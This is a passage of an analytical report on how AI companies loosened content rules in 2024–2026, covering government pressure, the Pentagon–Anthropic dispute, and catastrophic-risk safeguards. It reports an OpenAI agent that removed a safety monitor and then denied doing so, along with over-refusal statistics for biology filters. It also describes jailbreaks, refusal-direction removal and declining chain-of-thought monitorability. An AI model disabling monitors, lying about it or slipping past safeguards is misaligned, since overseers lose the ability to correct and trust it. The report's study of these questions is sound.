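The next update, by contrast, apparently did worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), released on October 7, the same day as the institute's rating, has a section on users under 18. GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.904 on sexual content, compared with 0.984 for its predecessor. Out of 1,000 difficult prompts, that would mean 96 answers that broke the rules instead of 16.

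If those figures are right, the model became worse at following a rule that OpenAI had just tightened. The prompts were unusually hard and filters could have caught many of the answers, so the figures don't mean that six times as many teenagers saw sexual content. OpenAI had relied on filters in this way before, when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on the general test of prohibited sexual content and the company added a further safeguard to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. The institute found that ChatGPT refused sexual role play every time, but its testers had finished nine days before the update, so the finding doesn't show how well the filters worked for GPT-6 Luna.

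The decline did not affect all of OpenAI's models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that series, OpenAI said that Astra applied the limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a cheaper model can matter more for teenagers, because many of them use the free version. OpenAI has also released newer models since, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so the October scores cover one update and do not show a lasting trend.

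## Government pressure on political speech and military use

Pressure from senators and regulators helped tighten the rules for teenagers. On other subjects, the US government pushed AI companies to allow more. Republicans complained that chatbots leaned left, and the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to drop their limits on military use. Government pressure is a third possible explanation for the looser rules, alongside competition and the correction of over-refusal. It overlaps with competition because the government is also a very large customer.

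### Political speech before and after January 2025

| Date | What the government did | What a company did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | OpenAI's first Model Spec makes objectivity the default |
| January 20, 2025 | Donald Trump takes office | |
| February 12, 2025 | | OpenAI rewrites the Spec around "intellectual freedom" |
| March 2025 | The House Judiciary Committee's chairman demands records from 16 technology companies | |
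| April 2025 | | Meta advertises fewer political refusals in Llama 4 |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs an order against "woke AI" | |
| August 2025 | | Meta takes on a conservative adviser on bias |
| December 11, 2025 | The White House budget office tells agencies how to apply the order | |

OpenAI published its rewrite of the Spec 23 days after the inauguration. Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House in January to announce a data centre project, so the company had good reason to want the administration's goodwill. An OpenAI spokesperson denied to TechCrunch that the changes were made to appease the administration, and said they reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control. The 2024 Spec gives the denial some support, because six months before the election it already told OpenAI's models to be objective by default and not to try to change users' minds.

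OpenAI's February rewrite can't have been a response to the committee's letters or to Trump's order, because both came later. But Republicans had complained about biased chatbots for years, and a company can adapt to a new government before anyone asks it to. There are also explanations other than politics. By early 2025 xAI was selling Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and OpenAI's own models had become more likely to refuse political requests. Any of these could have led OpenAI to write the same text in the same month, so the dates don't show why it made the change.

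The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, suspected that the Biden administration had applied the opposite pressure by pushing the companies to censor AI, so he asked them for their communications with it. According to Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI*, Biden's order on AI had warned of discrimination and stressed accountability for it. If governments influenced chatbots' political answers in 2025, they had probably done so before, and the direction of that influence changed with the president.

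The content of a company's rule change is better evidence of political motive than its timing. OpenAI's principle applies to every side, and a model that follows it will argue against any voter's preferred candidate. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was not trying to please one party, because a neutral rule also pleases whichever party thought the old one was biased against it.

About two weeks after Trump's order, Meta took on Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for his campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, to advise it on political bias in its AI. The appointment was part of a settlement with Starbuck, who had sued in April after Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the Capitol. The lawsuit is enough to explain the timing, and Meta needed to correct false accusations by its chatbot whoever they were about. But it didn't need an adviser from one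 political camp just to fix false statements. Nobody has shown that his advice changed a particular rule.

### What the "woke AI" order requires

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

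Trump justified the order with examples of over-correction. One image model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. A chatbot had said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Defenders of looser content rules and many of Trump's opponents would call both results mistakes. The order is harder to defend as a neutral standard, because the only dogma it names is one his own party opposes. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, removed the reference to that dogma when he restated the principle in guidance for agencies.

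That guidance, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, mostly concerns documentation. An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. If the agency needs more assurance, it can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of political bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

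Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

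If a vendor offers an agency a chatbot with standing instructions not to take sides on abortion, it could probably keep those instructions by disclosing them, because the order lets companies meet the neutrality principle by being open about such judgments. A hidden instruction to favour one side would break the principle. Neither document requires companies to reduce their chatbots' refusals.

*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly points out that agencies may still buy any particular model. It also calls the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government buys so much. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too weakly. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions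 for putting the principles into its contracts.

The order may have more influence outside federal offices than its terms suggest. Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but at the signing he urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that trains one model for all its customers might change it for everyone to avoid trouble with the government. The government's influence would be hard to detect, because a company could make the same change to satisfy its users.

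### How the military rules changed

The rules on military use began to loosen under Biden.

| Company and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | A ban on "military and warfare" and on weapons development | A ban on using its services to harm people, including by developing or using weapons |
| Meta, November 2024 | A ban on military, warfare and espionage uses of Llama | The same ban, with exceptions for US defence and security agencies and their contractors, and for four close allies |
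| Google, February 2025 | A promise not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms | A promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

OpenAI lifted its ban on military use except for weapons, so armies could use its models for tasks such as accounting and network security. Meta kept its general ban on military use but made exceptions for the US government and for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It added more allies in 2025, but other armies, such as China's, would still break the terms by using Llama. This distinction between countries was mostly symbolic, since anyone can download Llama, and researchers linked to China's army had already adapted an older version.

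Google's change went furthest. In 2018, the company promised not to build certain technologies for any customer. Its new principles do not specify whether it would help design a weapon, only that any such work would have human oversight and follow widely accepted principles of law.

The Pentagon's demand for AI is a better explanation for the changes than Trump's return to office, because it lasted through both the Biden and Trump presidencies. Trump's return can't explain the first two changes, since OpenAI made its change a year earlier and Meta announced its exception the day before the 2024 election. Google's leaders gave another reason in February 2025, writing that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should win. Companies may sincerely believe this, and it also makes profitable contracts easier to defend.

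### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

Government influence is documented in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whereas it is only inferred in the changes discussed so far. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the emails and meetings in detail.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The defence department was content with these terms for some time. It granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

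That autumn the department, which by then called itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. This is the clearest documented case of an AI company agreeing to loosen its rules at a government's request.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" terms in all its AI service contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act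 to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. According to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, the "supply-chain risk" label he used is more often given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

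### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same Friday. It said its red lines included mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI (2026) said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected.

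| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two bans | "All lawful purposes" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned even where the law allows it | A red line that rests on existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | No directing of such weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, plus filters that OpenAI runs |

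OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains the last row. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates and updates the filters that check for violations of its red lines. Anthropic had stricter wording but no technical means of enforcing it, and it couldn't see how the department used Claude. Which arrangement restrains the military more depends on whether OpenAI's filters can detect a forbidden use and whether the company would block one that the department called lawful.

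Critics doubted that the red lines meant much. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes the weapons clause's condition, which matters because the Pentagon writes much of the policy itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban the weapons. After the criticism, Altman said OpenAI would add an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which brought its terms closer to Anthropic's.

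### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

Defenders of the Pentagon's position argue that the elected president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, and that an unelected supplier like Anthropic shouldn't be able to forbid a lawful use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful military uses.

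For example, Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. An officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

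Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he meant it, Anthropic's two bans would have barely restricted the department. The Pentagon's defenders can answer that the government and the courts should decide what counts as "mass surveillance" in doubtful cases.

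Critics reply that laws written for older technology are a poor limit. Amodei told the department that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law doesn't address. For instance, agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. Analysts reading these records by hand could follow only a few people closely. A model could assemble profiles of millions, and each purchase might still be lawful.

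Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. A manufacturer often knows better than the buyer how its product fails, and Amodei presented the limits as advice about the model's weaknesses, not as an attempt to second-guess commanders. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The government would then have lost one company's help but none of its powers, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military.

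The defenders' argument is strongest for uses that Congress has considered and allowed. But Congress never imagined much of what AI makes possible, and the critics' argument is strongest there, so "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A private contract is still a weak substitute for legislation, because the next supplier can leave the clause out.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon did not have to buy Claude, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, agreed that it could choose any supplier it liked. The lawsuits concern the government's punishment of Anthropic.

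Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so two courts reviewed the decision. The law in Judge Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On August 27, 2026, Lin set aside the supply chain risk designation under that law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic could not access or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

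On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second designation, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the reasoning. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions don't matter. Even if Anthropic has no remote switch, the majority reasoned, the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

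The majority's reasoning about control is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI deal. If a supplier's ability to change its safeguards is a security risk, OpenAI seems to pose a greater one than Anthropic did, because it runs and updates the filters on the Pentagon's system. But OpenAI had accepted the department's clause, and the department may have trusted it more for that reason.

The second designation remains in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since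 2018. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

### Whether rivals' acceptance weakened Anthropic

Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows that he used their willingness as leverage before OpenAI had signed anything. Anthropic also lost some business to competitors. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to another company's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

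The Pentagon remained interested in Claude after OpenAI's deal, and having a capable model still gave Anthropic bargaining power. On March 4, days after that deal and one day after Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

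OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Some consumers also sided with Anthropic, pushing Claude past ChatGPT to first place in Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported.

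The government's penalty threatened Anthropic much more than competition from its rivals did. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it told the court that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The actual loss may be far smaller, because Anthropic made that forecast while seeking relief and before Lin blocked much of what the government had done.

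In the two-firm game, a penalty of 15 on loosening was enough to keep both companies strict, but the Pentagon penalized strictness instead. If a strict firm loses the 15, each company earns 25 more by loosening, whatever its rival does, compared with 10 when there is no penalty. Judge Karen Henderson saw the same incentive in her dissent in Washington, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, a supplier's acceptance of "all lawful uses" will be weak evidence of whether it thinks those terms are safe.

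## Whether looser content rules weaken catastrophic-risk safeguards

Most of the rules that AI companies loosened between 2024 and 2026 concerned content that shocks, insults or humiliates, though the Pentagon also pressed companies about war and surveillance. Catastrophic-risk safeguards are meant to prevent much worse outcomes, such as a model helping someone grow a deadly virus or attack a power grid, or escaping the control of the people who run it. People disagree about whether loosening the content rules also weakens these safeguards.

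### The case for separation and the case for a link

Those who see content rules and catastrophic-risk safeguards as separate problems point out that companies judge an erotic story by taste, age and consent, but a laboratory protocol by how much closer it would bring a determined attacker to a weapon. Biologists and security researchers can assess the protocol while other staff decide about content such as caricatures, and the two groups need filters that look for different things. On this view, allowing a love scene does not weaken biosecurity. It may even help, because reviewers can spend more time on dangerous requests, and users who meet fewer pointless refusals have less reason to learn jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

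In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz proposed splitting the first Model Spec's single rule on dangerous information into two, one about catastrophic harm and one about self-harm, because one of them had to be far more robust to workarounds. A commenter guessed that he meant the rule about catastrophic harm, and disagreed. OpenAI in effect made the split in February 2025, when it moved self-harm into its own section.

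People who see a link between content rules and catastrophic-risk safeguards first note that the same executives, advised by specialists, decide whether to launch an adult mode and whether to release a model that can write cyberattacks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews catastrophic risks and recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. They overruled Jang's team about the flattering version of ChatGPT, so they could overrule this group too.

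Training a model to refuse less often could also make it more helpful to someone building a weapon, if its refusals come from one general tendency to decline. Critics worry too that once a company accepts "our rivals allow it" as a reason to relax one rule, employees will have a weaker case against relaxing the next.

Steven Adler, the former product safety lead at OpenAI, argued in an October 2025 essay that companies that want to build far more powerful technology must first show that they can be trusted with today's risks. He treated the handling of erotica as evidence about a company's character, so his argument doesn't depend on looser content rules causing catastrophic risk. If those rules only reveal that a company is careless, forcing it to ban erotica again would remove a warning sign without reducing the danger.

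### Help with weapons in the Model Spec

OpenAI relaxed its treatment of sensitive content in the February 2025 Model Spec, but the same document barred its models from giving detailed, actionable steps that could lead to large-scale harm. This included any steps for "creating, obtaining, magnifying, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model could describe gore for a historian but had to refuse anyone, including a historian, who asked for a nerve agent recipe. OpenAI also ruled out a "good cause" exception for research, and told the model to treat an answer written backwards, in cipher or in another language as if it were in plain English.

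Models could still share ordinary knowledge. For example, if a user asks whether Ebola is on the US government's list of specially regulated pathogens, the model should confirm that it is.

OpenAI's Model Spec has one gap that has nothing to do with context. Its exception for reworking material the user provides covers all restricted content, including weapons instructions. Read literally, it lets a model translate a weapons manual that the user pastes in. OpenAI's argument that a translation adds little risk is less convincing when the text is technical and the user can't read the original, because a better translation would then be real help. The exception doesn't cover sexual content involving minors, so on this point the Spec is stricter about that content than about biological weapons. OpenAI's filters may well block the translation anyway.

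By October 2025, OpenAI had changed how firmly it fixed each rule.

| | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards weapons of mass destruction | Banned whatever the context | Banned in the same words |
| Who could lift that ban in a conversation | OpenAI, in principle, through a system message | Nobody |
| Erotica and gore outside suitable contexts | Banned at the same level as weapons help | Banned at a lower level, which OpenAI can vary |
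| Request for steps to build a remotely detonated bomb | One-line refusal | Refusal, with an offer of harmless engineering advice |
| Request to multiply a dangerous pathogen | One-line refusal | One-line refusal |

OpenAI's edit separating the root and system levels made it easier to permit erotica and harder to bypass the weapons ban. This is close to what the separation view predicts. However, the ban is fixed only within a conversation, since OpenAI can rewrite the Spec at any time.

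The October 2025 version also opens with a list of red lines that OpenAI applies to every use of its models. One forbids helping to create "cyber, biological or nuclear weapons", which adds cyberweapons to the weapons named in the older rule. Explaining its approach in March 2026, OpenAI used a request for help with a bomb to illustrate that "hard safety boundaries" come before a user's instructions.

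The best evidence on the October 2026 version is Mowshowitz's comparison, which found that the red lines were unchanged and that only the Spec itself can still set root-level rules. He doesn't quote the detailed weapons rule, but he looked through the changes for important ones and listed none to that rule. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also describes most rules as defaults, with firm limits kept for cases where people need protection.

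OpenAI also added rules in 2026 that bear on loss of control. A model may not get around a prohibition by having another agent do the forbidden step. A root-level rule also requires it to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has told it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without that rule, a model that wrongly guessed it was in a test could do real damage. But OpenAI demoted the general rule on controlling side effects. This saddened Mowshowitz, although the assessment he got from an AI model was that the demotion made no practical difference.

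OpenAI relaxed its written rules on sensitive content but kept its written ban on weapons help. But a written ban is easy to keep, since few customers want help making nerve agents. OpenAI's models also don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before OpenAI published the 2026 version, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Biology and cyber safeguards since 2025

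What the companies built is a more demanding test, because these safeguards cost money and annoy customers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's main defence against Claude helping people with weapons. The researchers wrote down which kinds of content to allow and which to forbid, had a model generate many examples of each, and trained filters on them. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts on Claude, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

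In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters of this kind, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. To limit costs, OpenAI filters its conversations in two stages. A fast filter picks out those about biology, and a slower, more expensive reasoning model then checks only those to determine whether to block the answer.

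Neither filter screens for erotica or insults, so a company could drop all its rules on sexual content without changing either filter. This is probably the best argument for treating content rules and catastrophic-risk safeguards as separate.

Cybersecurity is harder, because defenders and attackers ask nearly the same questions. Someone who wants to fix a flaw in a program first has to find it, and may have to show that an attacker could exploit it. The companies have therefore started checking who is asking. In February 2026, OpenAI began giving verified security professionals fuller access to its models. That April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release and offered it to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in important software. By November it was selling one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).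 Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organizations in security or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

GPT-6 Astra has been the largest test of OpenAI's safeguards so far. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as "High" if they would make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if they would open new ones. In early August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in the model and was pausing some of its work. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them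 without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

OpenAI released the model in early September with stronger safeguards. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented this as the company going ahead "anyway" because it had spent years on research and made big bets. The evidence partly supports both this reading and a more favorable one. OpenAI slowed its most valuable product at a time of fierce competition, which a company that cared only about users would not have done. But it found its answer within about a month, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that was long enough.

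InfoQ reports that the same system card shows a substantial decline in how well OpenAI can monitor Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This should worry people more than the speed, because monitors read that reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful. A company can therefore add filters against outside attackers while getting worse at detecting misbehavior by the model itself. Rules on erotica or caricatures don't explain the decline, so someone who followed only the content rules would have missed it.

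### The over-refusal that these safeguards cause

The new filters have brought back some of the needless refusals that companies were trying to remove elsewhere. In 2026, a chatbot was probably more likely to refuse a cancer researcher's request for help with a routine protein than her request for a roast. Claude Opus 4.7 refused three quarters of ordinary protein-design tasks in RefusalBench, and filters caused most of Opus 5's failures on hard but harmless prompts.

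This roughly follows from the earlier trade-off example, since one wrong answer does so much more harm in biology. Vetting improves the trade-off because vetted users are less likely to be malicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 biology requests from the public is malicious, compared with one in 1,000,000 from vetted laboratories. A filter that blocks 10% of harmless requests would then block about 1,000 of them for every malicious request from the public, but about 100,000 for every malicious request from the laboratories. A company can reasonably keep the filter for the public and relax it for the laboratories. This disadvantages people without an institution behind them, such as students, hobbyists and scientists in poorer countries, who may find it hard to prove who they are.

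Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to block far fewer biology requests on Fable 5 is harder to classify. It loosened the rules in the area where mistakes could do the most harm, and a critic might cite it as evidence that looser content rules weaken catastrophic-risk safeguards. But if the new filter still catches the dangerous requests, the company has corrected over-refusal without weakening the safeguard. Users can count the requests that now succeed, but only the company and its testers can measure how many dangerous ones the filter misses.

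### Whether the defences overlap inside the model

The technical argument that looser content rules weaken catastrophic-risk safeguards depends on the model's own refusals, because filters sit outside the model. The argument about refusals has some experimental support. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. For each model, they averaged the internal activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. Removing that direction made the models stop refusing many kinds of harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

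If a model relies on the same mechanism to refuse requests for insults and for help with explosives, a company that weakens the mechanism to permit insults could also weaken the model's refusals about explosives. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a related spillover. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's engineers saw a milder spillover when they trained models for adult mode and the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest.

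These results show that the effects of careless training can spread, but not that a company which relaxes one rule will train carelessly. Arditi and colleagues deliberately removed refusal from their models, whereas a company can train a model to write love scenes and refuse weapons help in the same run, then test for both. OpenAI's work on safe completions suggests that this can succeed. The company loosened its policy on illegal activity during that project, yet Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology were less often serious than o3's. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the looser policy was harmless. But if loosening one rule strongly weakened other safeguards, GPT-5's unsafe biology answers would likely have been serious more often than o3's.

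The overlap probably matters most for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safe completions and catastrophic capabilities in different chapters, in line with the separation view. A chapter between them covers robustness, including tests of jailbreaks in single messages and in long conversations. A trick that gets a model to write forbidden gore may also get it to write malware. Permissive rules could reduce this danger slightly, because fewer ordinary users would look for such tricks and share them. But if a company responded to complaints about refusals by training its models to give in more easily under pressure, it would weaken a defence that all its rules depend on.

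### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

AI companies also changed their catastrophic-risk rules, and OpenAI made one of the largest changes two months after it rewrote the Model Spec.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI had to test each model's ability to change people's beliefs, and it could not release a model that scored above "medium" in any category with safeguards in place. In 2024, persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above "low".

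In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks it tracked, concluding that it did not "fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI now tracked only risks that it considered plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks through investigations of influence operations, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and the Model Spec.

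There is a fair argument for covering persuasion with a content rule instead of a catastrophic-risk safeguard. A model that writes a persuasive speech doesn't kill thousands of people, and propaganda does its damage slowly, through the actions of many people. The content rule was also firm. In February 2025, OpenAI had already barred its models from writing material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, such as a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities. In October it placed this ban at root level.

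Under the old framework, OpenAI could not release a model that was too persuasive until it had reduced the danger. Under the new arrangement, the company can release a model no matter how persuasive tests show it to be, and tell the model not to manipulate anyone. The content rule also covers only targeted political manipulation. A chatbot that persuades a lonely user to depend on it breaks different rules, and the 2025 framework doesn't treat that as a catastrophic risk either.

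This is the clearest connection between content rules and catastrophic-risk safeguards, because OpenAI moved a risk from the safeguards to the content rules. Loosening the rule on political content would now also weaken the main protection against that risk, which the company once thought serious enough to block a release. The ban on targeted manipulation has held so far. But in a comment beside the rule, in both the February and October 2025 versions, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to let its models engage with more political content, so this rule is under pressure from the same wish for fewer refusals as the others.

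### Clauses about what rivals do

OpenAI added another provision in April 2025, writing that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

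The reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose an attacker tries two companies' models, and each attempt succeeds independently. If *a* and *b* are the chances of getting dangerous help from company A and company B, the chance of getting it from at least one is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The figures below are invented. In each row, company A relaxes its safeguards, so that *a* rises from 1% to 50%.

| Company B's safeguards | Attacker's chance before A relaxes | After A relaxes | Increase |
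|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (*b* = 1%) | 2.0% | 50.5% | 48.5 points |
| Almost none (*b* = 90%) | 90.1% | 95.0% | 4.9 points |

A's decision does about a tenth as much damage when B has already let the attacker in, so a company can sincerely say that matching a reckless rival adds little risk. But this estimate depends on the two models being equally capable and on B staying reckless. If A's model is better, the attacker gains much more from it than the table suggests. Regulators might also make B fix its model within weeks, or might find it harder to act once A has matched B.

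Open models raise the same problem, and nobody can reverse it once they are released. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, considered whether capable open models make a document like the Spec irrelevant, since anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. They may for instructions that are already easy to find, but not for the abilities of the strongest models, as long as companies keep those models closed. Astra has abilities that OpenAI had never seen in an earlier model, so the existence of a weaker open model is a poor reason to loosen its safeguards.

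OpenAI wrote down in advance when it might follow a rival in a race to the bottom. That is alarming, but it is more accountable than doing so quietly, because the company must announce it. When Astra reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI added safeguards and did not lower its requirements. Anthropic had a similar clause in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, so the idea did not come from OpenAI, the company with the looser content rules.

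### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic went further in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version of its policy made this promise more conditional, saying the company would consider delaying development if it judged both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

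Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This could well be true, but it is also the reasoning the two-firm game predicts from a company that would prefer everyone to be strict but will not be strict alone. The new condition is easy to escape, because a company in a close race can nearly always doubt that it is ahead.

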